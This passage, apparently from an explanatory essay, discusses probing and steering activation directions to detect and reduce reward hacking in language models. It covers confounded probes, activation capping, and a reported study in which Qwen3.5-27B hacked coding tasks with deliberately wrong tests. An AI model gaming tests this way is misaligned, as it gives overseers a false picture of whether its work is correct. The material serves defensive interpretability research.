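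| Direction removed | Activation afterwards | Chance of dropping repeats |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 98% |
| (0.8, 0.6), from unmatched examples | (−0.12, 0.16) | 6% |
| (1, 0), from matched examples | (0, 1) | 98% |

The probe built from unmatched prompts makes a pure habit look like targeted exploitation. The remedy is to build the direction from pairs of prompts that are identical except for the flaw. The same remedy applies to real activations, although they have thousands of dimensions and are much harder to separate.

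Removing a random direction is a weak control because it hardly changes the activations. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random direction typically contains only about 1.4% of an activation's length. A better control removes a direction that has a similar effect on the activations but a different meaning. The coding-success direction used by Beigi and colleagues is closer to this.

Meek, Cox and colleagues found a confound of this kind in real transcripts (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, 2026). They analysed 103 runs of Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks with deliberately wrong tests, and 42 of the runs ended in a successful hack. They computed one activation direction for passages about hacking and another for passages in which the model declined to hack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, so if both kinds of passage shift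 the activations equally far, a probe using only the hacking direction would respond about a third as strongly to a refusal as to a hack.

Both kinds of passage tend to come late in the reasoning, when the model is deciding how to finish, so a probe for hacking could partly detect that a decision is near. Meek and colleagues scaled the two directions to the same length and subtracted one from the other, which cancels the part they share.

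Meek and colleagues then used the resulting direction to limit hacking. Their method, called capping, lowers an activation's score along the direction to a set threshold whenever the score exceeds it, and otherwise does nothing. Because capping leaves most activations unchanged, it disrupts the model less than subtracting the same amount from every activation. They report that their interventions substantially reduced hacking without a comparable loss of coherence or capability, and that directions found in coding also reduced hacking in other domains.

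This makes the direction useful for prevention, but it does not show that the hacks were targeted. A direction that separates hacking from declining to hack might represent a willingness to break the rules. When Meek and colleagues translated the direction into words, the hacking end was associated with "trick" and "disguise", and the other end with "confirm" and "correct". Suppressing the direction could make a model more honest regardless of what information it has about the tests.

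To test for targeting, researchers would have to change only the model's representation of the flaw while it writes the program. For the record-sorting model, they could compare its activations when the visible tests count the records with its activations when they don't, then insert the part that differs from the first case into a run of the second. If the exploit is targeted, the model should now keep the repeated records and sort them correctly. A program that doesn't work would suggest instead that the insertion damaged the model.

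A useful comparison would be to apply the same change to a model that learned to drop repeats by copying examples, if other tests had already shown that this habit does not depend on the evaluator. The change should not affect this model's behaviour. If the model also began keeping the repeated records, the intervention must have altered more than information about the evaluator.

A negative result would be less informative, because an exploit that survives the ablation could still be targeted. The model may encode the flaw in several directions, and if the test code is still in the prompt, later layers can extract the information again after researchers remove it. To interpret the result, researchers would need to check that new probes, trained on later layers after the ablation, can no longer recover the information.
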